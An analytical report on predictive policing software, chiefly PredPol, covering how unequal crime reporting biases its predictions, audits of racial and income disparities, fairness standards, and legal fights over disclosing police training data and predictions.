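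The researchers fitted one model to all the crimes in the simulation and another to only the reported ones, using about four years of data. Both models were similar to PredPol's, but they used cells one kilometre across and allowed a crime to raise the predicted risk in neighbouring cells. For each of the next 189 days, the researchers used each model to select the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7 percent of the city. They repeated the simulation 50 times and compared the selected cells with the 50 that had the highest true expected crime.

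The model gave each district about the right number of hot spots when it was fitted to all crimes, but fitting it to reported crimes shifted hot spots from districts where few victims reported to districts where many did.

| District | Share of residents victimised | Share of victims who reported | Hot spots predicted from reported crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% of the true number |
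| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | Too few |
| Engativá | 11% | 20% | Too few |
| Tunjuelito | 17% | 23% | About right |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% of the true number |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | Too many |
| Antonio Nariño | 15% | 33% | Too many |

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate. Police following the model would have sent Usaquén about a fifth of the patrols it should have received. Kennedy, a district of more than a million people, gained an average of 3.3 hot spots a day. Antonio Nariño gained 0.64 a day, but it is much smaller.

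The researchers also looked for the lowest level of actual crime at which the model would select a cell. This averaged 0.27 crimes a day in Kennedy and 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, so a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime to get a patrol. Only the comparison is meaningful, because they scaled down the population to speed up the simulation.

Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate partly corrects the bias. In the earlier example, dividing 60 by 0.6 and 40 by 0.4 gives 100 burglaries in each district. In the simulation, this brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but the model often placed them in the wrong cells. When only 13 percent of victims report, chance largely determines which cells produce any reports, and dividing every cell's prediction by the same rate does not restore the missing reports. Akpinar and colleagues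 concluded that a full correction would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

A simple moving average of past crime in each cell produced much the same bias as the aftershock model, so replacing PredPol with an ordinary map of reported crime would not remove the bias.

The study is good evidence that unequal reporting can move patrols even when the software uses no arrest data and fits the crime pattern almost perfectly. It is a poor guide to how far patrols would move in an American city, because victims in Bogotá reported a far smaller share of crimes than American victims do, and the reporting rate in the highest district was 2.5 times that in the lowest. If the share of car thefts reported varies only from 70 to 80 percent within Los Angeles, the distortion there would be much smaller. The survey also grouped reporting rates by where victims live, but people are often victimized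 elsewhere.

### What 911 logs add

Raw 911 logs differ from crime reports. The differences matter for HunchLab, which used calls for service, and for the one known PredPol customer that used calls about gunfire.

Some calls are unfounded. A caller may report a burglary next door when the neighbour forgot a key and climbed in through a window. The log will still show a burglary call unless the department removes it or corrects the category after an officer visits.

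Some 911 calls are duplicates. A shooting on a crowded street might prompt ten calls, while one beside an empty warehouse prompts none. Software that counts calls rather than incidents would give the crowded street ten times the weight of a street where one person called. Dispatchers can link calls about the same incident, but an auditor would need to know whether they did so before the data reached the vendor.

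A caller may also be suspicious of someone because of their race. Suppose residents of a mostly white neighbourhood repeatedly call about Black men who are walking through and have done nothing wrong. If the software counts these calls, it will raise the neighbourhood's predicted risk and send patrols there, where officers may stop more Black men. An audit that looked only at the race of residents in each prediction box would count this as extra policing of white people.

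Crime reports exclude many of these calls, but officers may not treat every complaint alike. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* describes research in Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime.

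It is hard to tell from police records alone why some 911 calls lead to no crime report. Suppose police receive 50 burglary calls from each of two districts, and officers write 40 crime reports in the first and 25 in the second. The second district may have had more false alarms, or officers there may have dismissed more genuine burglaries. To find out, an auditor would have to contact a sample of the callers whose calls led to no report.

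PredPol's co-founder Brantingham tested how much such decisions affect the fitted model by removing between 2 and 20 percent of crimes from a real dataset, or adding the same shares. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that in his test, adding 10 percent noticeably changed the model's parameters, while removing crimes did so only when the share was substantial. This is somewhat reassuring about small errors, but stable parameters do not guarantee fair patrols. If officers dismiss burglaries mainly on a few blocks, those blocks can lose their boxes while the parameters for the whole city barely change.

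### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues simulated a mixture of public reports and officers' discoveries in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared PredPol's published formula with two ordinary hot spot maps, which show the smoothed density of past crimes. One map used the last month of crime data, and the other about a year.

Each simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. On the first day, the software received all recorded crimes from the previous year. After that, it received only new crimes that simulated officers detected or the public reported. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers would detect 75 percent and four about 94 percent.

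The researchers ran eight scenarios 20 times each, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and public reports or none. In the scenarios with public reports, each crime had a 40 percent chance of being in the data regardless of patrols, a rate they calculated from national survey figures.

PredPol detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five scenarios when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But over the 300 days, patrols became more unequal between individual neighbourhoods in all eight PredPol scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. Four of the eight scenarios included reports from the public, so adding these reports did not stop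 the inequality from growing, at least while officers' discoveries stayed in the data.

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes PredPol used. With only aggravated assaults, patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios. In the all-crime scenarios, the places that most often received too many officers for their share of crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white. Lum and Isaac's result for drug offences in Oakland therefore does not show which neighbourhoods would be over-policed in another city or for other crimes.

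The detection rule probably makes the feedback too strong for many offences. An officer somewhere in a neighbourhood is unlikely to discover half of its burglaries, and the researchers did not account for patrols deterring crime. They also treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so the simulation's "true" crime included any bias in those records.

Semsar and colleagues gave every neighbourhood the same 40 percent reporting rate, and they acknowledge that different rates would affect the results. The simulation may understate the shift of patrols towards Black neighbourhoods for aggravated assault if Black residents of Baltimore report violence more often than white residents, as the 2023 national figures suggest. It may instead overstate the shift if residents of those neighbourhoods became less willing to call the police after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died from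 injuries he suffered in police custody in 2015.

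## What have audits of PredPol found about race and income?

In most of the places researchers have examined, PredPol's algorithm recommended patrols more often in poorer, Black and Latino areas. It is harder to say whether this was unfair, partly because the three main studies made different comparisons. The Markup compared PredPol's actual predictions with the population of each city. In Los Angeles, PredPol's founders compared arrests when patrols were guided by the algorithm with arrests when they were guided by police analysts. The founders then compared two versions of an algorithm in Indianapolis.

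### Who lived in the most-targeted areas?

The Markup, working with Gizmodo, matched the 5.9 million leaked predictions to 2018 census data for block groups, the smallest areas with recent data, which had about 1,600 residents on average. In each of the 38 jurisdictions, the reporters ranked the block groups by number of predictions and compared the residents of the top and bottom 5 percent with the population of the whole jurisdiction.

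| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was higher in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions (84 percent), the most-targeted areas had a higher share of "Black or Latino" residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. If the reporters counted every jurisdiction where either group was overrepresented, this figure would be high by chance alone, just as two coin tosses produce at least one head 75 percent of the time. The figure for White residents is easier to interpret. They were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas in only 8 jurisdictions, when roughly half, or 19, would be expected if the predictions had nothing to do with race.

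On average, the Black share of the population in the most-targeted areas was 28 percent higher than in the whole jurisdiction, the Latino share 16 percent higher and the White share 17 percent lower. These are relative differences, so in a city where 20 percent of residents are Black, a typical most-targeted area would be about 26 percent Black. Some places had much larger gaps. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median block group was 26 percent Black, compared with 51 percent for the most-targeted block groups.

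For each jurisdiction, the reporters also calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The median correlation between predictions and population was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for White residents. These correlations are weak, since even the strongest, −0.26, would account for only about 7 percent of the variation in how block groups ranked. The correlations varied a lot between jurisdictions, which The Markup thought might be because some were much more segregated than others.

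The link with income was about as strong as the link with race. The median correlation was 0.27 for households earning less than $45,000 and −0.21 for those earning more than $200,000. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas. In Decatur, Georgia, a third of low-income households lived in two block groups, each of which received more than 11,000 predictions in almost three years. The Markup analysed race and income separately, so its results do not show whether race was still linked to predictions among areas with similar incomes.

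The evidence on public housing is more precise because the reporters could count predictions at known addresses without using census data. In 10 jurisdictions, PredPol predicted crime on blocks with public housing nearly every day.

### Large areas and empty car parks

A block group contained 28 blocks on average, but a prediction box covers only about one block, so a prediction in a mostly White block group could have fallen on a mostly Latino block, or the reverse.

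The Markup compared individual blocks within 135 block groups, using 2010 census data and choosing block groups whose racial make-up had changed little since then. In 89 of them (66 percent), the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. In one mostly White block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost all the residents were Latino. This suggests that analysing whole block groups understated the disparity. But the comparison covered only 2 percent of the block groups, and stable neighbourhoods may not be typical.

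Many predictions also fell on places where nobody lives. The reporters looked more closely at the predictions in ten jurisdictions that did not follow the general pattern for race and income. In some, such as Farmers Branch, many predictions were for commercial sites in wealthier, White neighbourhoods. The analysis had counted these predictions towards the people living nearby.

This is a reasonable explanation for the exceptions, but the same problem could affect the jurisdictions that fit the pattern. A busy shopping centre would also make low-income housing beside it look heavily targeted. The Markup does not report a similar check of those jurisdictions, so commercial sites may have exaggerated the disparity in some of them.

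### Predictions and arrests

Eleven departments gave The Markup usable arrest records. In all of them, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, the rate was nearly seven times as high.

However, arrests in the predicted areas were about as common on days with a prediction as on days without one. In the 10 departments where the reporters compared weekly averages, they found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. The predictions therefore seem to have been for places where police already made many arrests, without noticeably changing the number. The data also do not support PredPol's claim that its software was likely to reduce arrests by deterring crime.

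These results cannot show what happens when officers follow the predictions, because almost no department provided records of whether they did. Plainfield's records showed few visits to the predicted areas, but The Markup could not tell at the time whether the records were complete.

The Markup concluded that the algorithm "at best, reproduced how officers have been policing". A high arrest rate in an area is consistent with that, but also with more crime there, so arrest records alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

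### Did those areas have more crime?

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that some areas had more boxes because their residents reported more crime. He said the software helped police "protect the neighborhoods most at risk of victimization", according to The Markup. The reporters answered that people differ in how often they report crimes, and cited federal figures showing that people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less.

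The journalist Singal (2022), in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, objected that such differences in reporting are far too small to explain the pattern. In federal survey data for 2006 to 2010, 54 percent of White victims of violence and 46 percent of Black victims did not report the crime. In 2008, Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as White people to be victims of a completed violent crime. With those reporting rates, the ratio in police records would be about 2.6, so unequal reporting would exaggerate the gap, but most of it would reflect a real difference in victimization.

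Singal also criticised The Markup for giving multiples without the underlying numbers. It had reported that the most-targeted areas of Birmingham, Alabama, had about double the city's average Latino share. About 4 percent of Birmingham's residents are Latino, so the share in those areas was about 8 percent.

Singal is right that a racial disparity in predictions does not by itself show bias, and that The Markup should have compared the predictions with some measure of crime. But national figures on violence cannot show that PredPol marked the right blocks. Many of its customers used it for burglary and vehicle crime, where the racial gap in victimisation may be quite different. The Markup's later accuracy test in Plainfield does not settle whether the blocks were right, because it compared the predictions with police records.

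### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

Brantingham and colleagues asked whether the algorithm changed whom the police arrested. They used arrests from the Los Angeles trials, in which a random draw each day decided whether officers received the algorithm's boxes or an analyst's. If the algorithm sent officers to places where they arrested more Black or Latino people, those groups should have made up a larger share of arrests on algorithm days.

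| Division and source of boxes | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, analyst | 1,016 | 12% | 69% | 20% |
| Foothill, algorithm | 1,092 | 11% | 69% | 20% |
| North Hollywood, analyst | 1,614 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| North Hollywood, algorithm | 1,531 | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| Southwest, analyst | 2,840 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| Southwest, algorithm | 2,702 | 67% | 30% | 3% |

(The table covers only these three groups. The researchers scaled up North Hollywood's algorithm days to match its larger number of analyst days.)

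The shares were almost identical, and a test across the three divisions gave a p-value of 0.70. Differences this large would be common even if the algorithm had no effect.

This result is limited reassurance, because only about 3 percent of these arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on algorithm days took place in the boxes. The test therefore mostly compares arrests made elsewhere in the same divisions, and even a large racial shift inside the boxes would barely have changed the totals.

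Combining the divisions also hides a possible difference in Southwest, where arrests of White people fell by a third, from 110 on analyst days to 73 on algorithm days, while arrests of Black and Latino people each fell by about 4 percent. The p-value for Southwest alone is about 0.05. The difference may be due to chance, since Southwest was singled out after the results were known, and the researchers found no evidence in their own check that the divisions differed.

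The arrests inside the boxes are more relevant. Police made 169 in the analysts' boxes and 326 in the algorithm's. The racial shares again did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), but the numbers were small. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70 percent of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's. The true change in that share could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

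Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to extra crime, since the algorithm had chosen places where more crime occurred. They divided the arrests in the boxes by the crimes reported there:

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

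The number of arrests relative to crime differed significantly only in Foothill, where it was lower in the algorithm's boxes. So the algorithm does not seem to have led officers to make more arrests for a given amount of crime.

The crime totals behind these rates are surprisingly high, though. The paper gives 1,937 crimes for the algorithm's boxes in Southwest over 117 days, or nearly 17 a day in 20 boxes. An average LAPD division received about 23 crime reports a day across its whole area. The totals may cover a longer period than the days the boxes were in use, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The rates could still be a fair guide to how busy the two sets of boxes were, but they are probably not the share of crimes that led to an arrest.

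### What the Los Angeles comparison leaves open

The trial compared the algorithm with existing practice, so it cannot show that existing practice was fair. If officers in a division arrest twice as many Black people as they should wherever they patrol, they will do so on both analyst days and algorithm days, and the study will find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no guidance on whether the arrests were biased.

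They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They combined arrests for all types of crime, so extra drug arrests in the boxes could have gone unnoticed if arrests for other crimes had fallen.

The algorithm in the trial predicted only burglary and vehicle crime. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses crimes that depend on officers' discretion. Their finding is therefore poor evidence about places like Piscataway, where PredPol predicted drug crime. Mohler similarly told Indiana Public Media that bias was possible if someone fed "the wrong type of data" into such an algorithm.

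Jabri found that arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell where officers received a box, but arrests of Black people did not. The difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the eight neighbouring squares (p = 0.02), but not for the boxes alone (p = 0.09). Jabri also found that patrols in the boxes disproportionately increased arrests of Black people in traffic incidents, but not for serious property crime.

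The two studies do not contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues compared PredPol's patrol boxes with a human analyst's, while Jabri compared having a box with not having one. If sending officers to any high-crime block widens racial gaps in arrests, the analyst's boxes could widen them too.

### The Indianapolis study

In their other study, the founders measured how much patrol each group would receive and tried to make the amounts equal. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), Mohler, Raje and colleagues fitted an aftershock model to Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and used it to choose 50 cells for each day of 2013. They did this separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft.

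They assumed that every chosen cell received the same amount of patrol. To calculate a group's patrol level, p, they divided the average number of its members living in each day's chosen cells by the number living in the whole city. For example, suppose a city has 100,000 White residents and 50,000 Black residents, and 500 of each live in the chosen cells. Then p is 0.5 percent for White residents and 1 percent for Black residents, so the patrol level for Black residents is 200 percent of the level for White residents.

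In the unadjusted model, Hispanic residents received 200 to 400 percent of the patrol level of White residents, depending on the crime, and Black residents received 150 to 250 percent. (The Markup's news story describes this as "up to 400 percent more", but 400 percent of the White level is 300 percent more.)

These figures do not directly measure PredPol's software. The researchers' cells were 300 metres across and had four times the area of a PredPol box. Their model also used the number of White, Black and Hispanic residents to help estimate each cell's background rate, whereas PredPol's published formula uses no population data.

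To even out the patrols, the researchers changed what the model tries to maximise when it is fitted:

L − χ × Σ(pₘ − pₘ′)²

L measures how well the model fits past crime. The sum adds the squared differences in patrol level between each pair of groups, m and m′, so it is zero when all groups receive equal patrol. χ sets how heavily the model penalises inequality. When χ is zero, the model only fits the crime data, and when χ is large, patrols are more equal but the fit is worse.

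With a large penalty, patrol levels became nearly equal, except for assault and burglary, where Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more patrol. The chosen cells moved towards the city centre and mostly White areas in the north and south.

Adjusting the model to be fairer made its predictions much less accurate. The unadjusted model's predictive accuracy index was 30 to 250 percent higher, depending on the crime, so for the same patrol area the adjusted model would have captured about 29 to 77 percent as much crime.

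Mohler and colleagues write that the fairer model still scored between 6 and about 15, and was "potentially more accurate" than human analysts, who scored below 3 in the earlier trials. But those analysts worked in Los Angeles, and scores from different places are not comparable. Only a test against analysts in Indianapolis could support the comparison.

MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol did not adopt the fairer version because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". PredPol also did not send the study to its police customers, which is hard to justify even if the company had good reasons to keep its original algorithm. A police chief deciding where to send officers would have wanted to know that two of the company's founders had found such a large disparity in a similar model.

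### Three standards of fairness

These studies can reach different verdicts on the same map because they use different standards.

One standard is equal exposure, meaning that each group should receive the same amount of patrol per resident. The Markup's comparison with the census implies something like this, and the Indianapolis researchers built it into their adjusted model. Robert Cheetham, who created HunchLab, said his company also tried to even out the number of predictions each neighbourhood received.

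Equal exposure makes most sense if patrols are mainly a burden, and sometimes they are. At the Buena Vista complex in Elgin, police arrested a resident's boyfriend for trespassing and weapons possession when he came to drop off money for their children. She then received an eviction notice, which she blamed on the arrest. (The arrest coincided with a PredPol prediction, but the police said the prediction had not led to it.)

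Patrols can also be a service people want. Singal cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81 percent of Black Americans and 83 percent of Hispanic Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. If burglary is twice as common in one neighbourhood as in others, giving them all the same patrols could leave its residents with too little protection.

A second standard is that the software should not make current practice worse. Brantingham and colleagues tested this in Los Angeles. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, argues that this is a more realistic goal for police departments than equal exposure, because equal exposure reduces accuracy so much. In one hypothetical case, matching patrols to the residential population reduced the expected benefit from 30 crimes to 17. But a department that already patrols unfairly could meet the second standard without improving.

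The third standard, which MacDonald and Singal use to defend the predictions, is that patrols should be in proportion to crime. It allows large racial disparities as long as they match real differences in crime. To apply it, an auditor needs to know how much crime there is, and police records of crime can be inaccurate.

Suppose a mostly Black district has 60 recorded offences and a mostly White district of the same size has 30. The software sends 67 percent of patrols to the first. Whether that is right depends on how the records came about:

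| How the records arose | Actual offences in the two districts | Share of patrols the first district should get | Verdict on sending 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police recorded every offence | 60 and 30 | 67% | Right |
| Victims reported 40% of burglaries in the first district and 60% in the second | 150 and 50 | 75% | Too few |
| Victims reported 60% of burglaries in the first district and 40% in the second | 100 and 75 | 57% | Too many |
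| Officers found 10% of drug offences in the first district and 5% in the second | 600 and 600 | 50% | Too many |

In all four cases, the software receives the same records and produces the same map. An auditor with only the records, the map and the census could not tell which case applied.

Mohler and colleagues accept this in the Indianapolis study. They write that the adjusted model may be fairer if biased arrests cause the high crime figures in minority neighbourhoods, but that the unadjusted model is preferable if people there really are victims of crime more often, because the adjusted one would move police away from them. They leave open which was true in Indianapolis.

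Police usually learn of the four crimes in that study from victims' reports, which makes the arrest explanation less likely. But victims could still differ in how often they report crimes, and officers in how they record them. Brantingham suggests that bias against victims is much more common in police data than bias against suspects, because police depend on the public to report most crimes. If so, the software would more often send too few patrols to minority neighbourhoods than too many. He offers this as a hypothesis, however, and says that precise figures on how police learn of crimes are "hard to come by".

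## What must an auditor see, and who can be made to disclose it?

Very different amounts of crime and policing can produce the same police records, so an auditor cannot judge a prediction system from its maps alone. Outsiders have obtained much of what they would need to audit PredPol, but they have not obtained all of it for any one department.

| What an auditor needs | The question it answers | What outsiders have for PredPol |
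|---|---|---|
| Training records, each marked with who started it (a caller, a victim or an officer) and whether it led to an arrest | How far did police choices shape the predictions? | Plainfield's crime reports, which do not show who started them |
| Event types, with the dates of any changes | Which crimes was the software predicting? | Labels on the leaked maps and some officials' accounts |
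| Model version, including how many years of data it used | Would the same records produce the same boxes? | The 2015 paper and the patents, but not the production code |
| Every prediction | Where did the software direct police? | Leaked predictions for 38 agencies, 2018 to 2021 |
| Patrol logs | Did officers go there, and for how long? | Plainfield's logs and the Los Angeles inspector general's figures |
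| Stops, searches and arrests | What happened to people there? | Arrests from 11 agencies and stops from eight |
| A measure of crime that does not depend on the police | Did the records reflect actual crime? | National survey estimates, but nothing for individual blocks |

Jabri probably came closer than any journalist to seeing everything an auditor must see, but the study does not name the jurisdiction, so the people who live there cannot use its findings.

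### Different records need different tests

An auditor with all of this could start by rerunning the model on the records as they stood on a past date. If the model did not produce the boxes officers received that day, the records would be incomplete or the model version wrong, and any later test would be unreliable.

The auditor would next rerun the model without the officer-initiated records. Suppose the department received 20 boxes for a shift, and 14 stay in place. The other six depended on records that officers had created. Those six could still be right, because removing the records would also remove drug sales from the data, even on streets where they were common.

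An auditor would need the patrol logs to check whether differences in recorded crime reflect differences in patrol time. Say officers spent 100 hours in district A and recorded ten drug offences, and spent 20 hours in district B and recorded two. The records show five times as much drug crime in A, but officers found one offence per ten hours in both districts. Patrol time alone would explain the gap, unless officers also searched people more often in one district. To check that, the auditor would need the stop and search records.

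Patrol logs are much less useful for burglaries that victims reported. For those, the auditor needs a survey of residents instead. For 911 calls, the auditor needs the record of how officers closed each call and interviews with some of the callers.

If the system was trained on arrests, the auditor can compare them with crime reports to see what share of recorded offences led to an arrest in each district. This works for robbery but not for drug possession, where the same officer usually writes the report and makes the arrest. The share for possession would therefore be close to 100 percent in every district, however unevenly officers had searched.

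### What police departments released

The Markup made more than 100 requests to 43 agencies for records of crimes, stops, arrests and use of force from 2018 to 2020. Eleven agencies supplied arrest records, eight supplied stop records, and five supplied use-of-force records, some of which were written reports that the reporters had to turn into data. Many agencies left out certain arrests, such as those of juveniles.

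Patrol logs were the hardest to get. Nearly every agency refused, and The Markup reports that many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer access the information. Portage, Michigan, released two days of logs out of nearly three years, and only Plainfield released enough to analyse.

If those agencies were right, they had let PredPol hold their only copy of the evidence of how they used its product. They could have avoided this with a contract that required the company to hand over the predictions and logs when the service ended.

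The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it used the software. Robert McCorquodale, the attorney who handled its records requests, cited "public safety and officer safety" and told The Markup that he would not want criminals to outwit the software. He said he was no expert but felt that "this is not a public record".

Residents also need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. Advocates in at least six cities did not know that their police used PredPol. One of them, the pastor Kenneth Brown, had chaired a task force on diversity and inclusion in Haverhill, Massachusetts, and the software never came up in its meetings.

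### What defendants learn

Criminal cases could in theory reveal predictions, because defence lawyers can challenge the reasons for a stop. At an August 2017 hearing before the New York Supreme Court (2017), Ellison Merkel, a lawyer for the Brennan Center, gave a hypothetical example from a law journal. Software predicts a car robbery, and the officers sent to the area see two women looking into a car's windows. They stop the women and find that one has an outstanding warrant and the other has drugs. Merkel asked whether the officers would have stopped them without the prediction.

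In practice, the women's lawyers would probably never hear of it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Markup that its members are not informed when crime prediction software leads to charges. Jumana Musa, who directs the association's Fourth Amendment Center, called this a "fundamental hurdle" to a fair defence. Prosecutors do not seem to know either. When the National District Attorneys Association asked a handful of its members, none had heard of the software being part of a case.

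A rule that only required prosecutors to share what they knew would achieve little unless officers wrote in their reports that a prediction had sent them to a location. One Border Patrol agent did record his reasons for a stop, which is how the agency's use of financial data became public. But a case like that reveals only why police stopped one person, not the records used to train the model.

### The Brennan Center's lawsuit

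The best-documented attempt to force disclosure concerned the New York Police Department (NYPD). In June 2016, the Brennan Center asked for nine categories of records under the state's Freedom of Information Law. According to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021), the NYPD rejected the whole request two weeks later on the grounds that the records would "reveal non-routine techniques and procedures". It rejected an appeal in August, and the Brennan Center sued in December.

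Only then did the department release anything. Its first documents were mostly redacted, but it did disclose that it had built its own prediction system after testing products from PredPol, Azavea and a smaller company, Keystats. (PredPol had left that trial after about three weeks. It had objected to the NYPD's fixed grid, which it said forced it to make predictions for boxes with almost no chance of a crime.)

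The Brennan Center then dropped its request for the algorithm and asked instead for the crime data fed into the model and the predictions it produced. In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (Jaffe 2017), the judge ordered the NYPD to release its emails with vendors, its predictions up to six months before the ruling, and notes by Evan Levine, the official who developed the model.

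Jaffe refused the request for input data on procedural grounds. The Brennan Center had first asked for the data in its reply to the NYPD's arguments, so the department had not had a proper chance to object. The Brennan Center would have to file a new request, which it planned to do, according to The Intercept's *Transparency Advocates Win Release of NYPD “Predictive Policing” Documents* (2018). The ruling therefore did not decide whether New York law protects training data, and even if it had, a trial court's decision would not have bound other courts.

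Jaffe rejected both sides' requests to reconsider. The Brennan Center had complained that the NYPD did not appear to have searched for records of how it used the predictions. The department released about 2,600 pages between November 2018 and April 2019, finishing almost three years after the original request.

The Brennan Center won the right to see the NYPD's past predictions, but the department had not kept most of them. Lesa Moore, who supervised the department's public-records litigation, swore that its prediction tool does not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions". PredPol kept its predictions, which is why the leak from its cloud storage was so informative.

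The released documents show what kinds of data the NYPD used. Levine's notes describe a test version of the department's model for shootings that added 911 calls about shots fired, seasonal patterns, and details such as whether a shooting was gang-related or domestic. An auditor could learn from the notes that this version used calls for service, but not how many calls there were or where they came from.

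The NYPD said that a 2009 privacy policy for its citywide surveillance network governed its predictive policing software. That policy required audits, but the department certified that it had searched for records of audits of the software and found none.

The 2016 request is finished, but similar disputes continue. In a separate case, the Brennan Center (2025) asked a court to make the NYPD re-release documents without redactions the Center called improper. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in February 2025 that a New York appeals court had ordered the department to release facial recognition contracts. Contracts can show what a department bought, but usually not the records used to train a system.

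### The arguments for secrecy

The NYPD argued mainly that disclosure would be unsafe. Levine warned that a skilled programmer who had the model's weights or code could "use public databases and make the same predictions", which criminals could then use to avoid the police or put officers in danger. If that is right, most of the data the model needs must already be public, so there is little reason to withhold the training records.

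Merkel replied that the Brennan Center wanted only data at least six months old. By then, she said, both crime and the algorithm, which kept learning, would have changed. That is reasonable for a model that changes quickly, but weaker for PredPol, whose boxes mostly stayed in the same places from one month to the next. A six-month-old map might therefore give a burglar a fair idea of the current one.

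Such a map may not help a burglar much, since officers often drove through the boxes without stopping and many of the locations were obvious. The safety argument also does not justify hiding the records from everyone, because a department could give an auditor access under a confidentiality agreement, which would protect victims' addresses too.

The other main argument was commercial. An NYPD official said that the vendors expected the department to keep their trial results "strictly confidential", that competition was fierce, and that publishing the results would discourage other companies from demonstrating products. Jaffe found that the official gave no facts showing that the emails were trade secrets. The vendors' nondisclosure agreements did not prove that disclosure would hurt them, and the claim that it would discourage other companies was "fatally speculative".

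The city's lawyer, Mbaye (2018), answered in *Affidavit in Support of Motion for Leave to Reargue* that courts had treated computer programs and mathematical models as trade secrets. Mbaye also argued that the judge could not know how burdensome producing years of predictions would be, since the original request set no time limit.

A vendor's code may well be a legitimate trade secret, and perhaps its method of preparing the data is too. But crime reports, event types and patrol logs describe what the police did. PredPol did not create a city's burglary reports, so it is hard to see how they could be its trade secret. For the same reason, public-records law can sometimes require the release of training data even when it cannot require the release of the software. Plainfield and Portage released crime reports of the kind PredPol used. A department can still refuse on grounds of safety, privacy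 or cost.

### Bans, oversight laws and federal guidance

Banning a predictive policing system does not make its records public. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, but its ordinance lets the city council approve it later if the council finds that the technology and its data are scientifically validated and will not perpetuate bias. Councillors would need to learn something about the training data to make that finding, but the ordinance does not require the police to publish data from the years when they used PredPol.

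Oversight laws require more disclosure, usually of policies. New York City's POST Act of 2020 makes the NYPD publish a policy for each surveillance technology that covers what it does, who can use it and how long the department keeps the data. The act does not require the NYPD to release training records.

Federal guidance does even less for someone auditing a local police department. The Justice Department published voluntary advice on predictive policing in a December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice, prepared under an executive order that President Trump revoked the next month. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess the risks of "high-impact" AI, including some law enforcement uses, and to publish lists of the AI they use, but these requirements don't cover city police. Border Patrol is a federal agency, but a public list of its AI systems would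 not include the financial records behind a stop.

### Europe

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, but only if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this does not prohibit crime prediction altogether.

The European Commission lists place-based prediction as "out of scope" in its guidelines on the ban. The law firm Freshfields says there is an exception if a system uses location data to profile a person. Software like PredPol or PRECOBS would therefore normally be legal. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore read the law differently.

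A score like Chicago's would come closer to being banned. But the ban also exempts systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, and a police force might argue that past arrests are such facts. Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that none had announced any action.

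The ban does not require anyone to disclose training data. Separate rules in the act cover "high-risk" systems, including some that police use to assess individuals, and give regulators, but not the public, access to the training data. Police systems are also listed in a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

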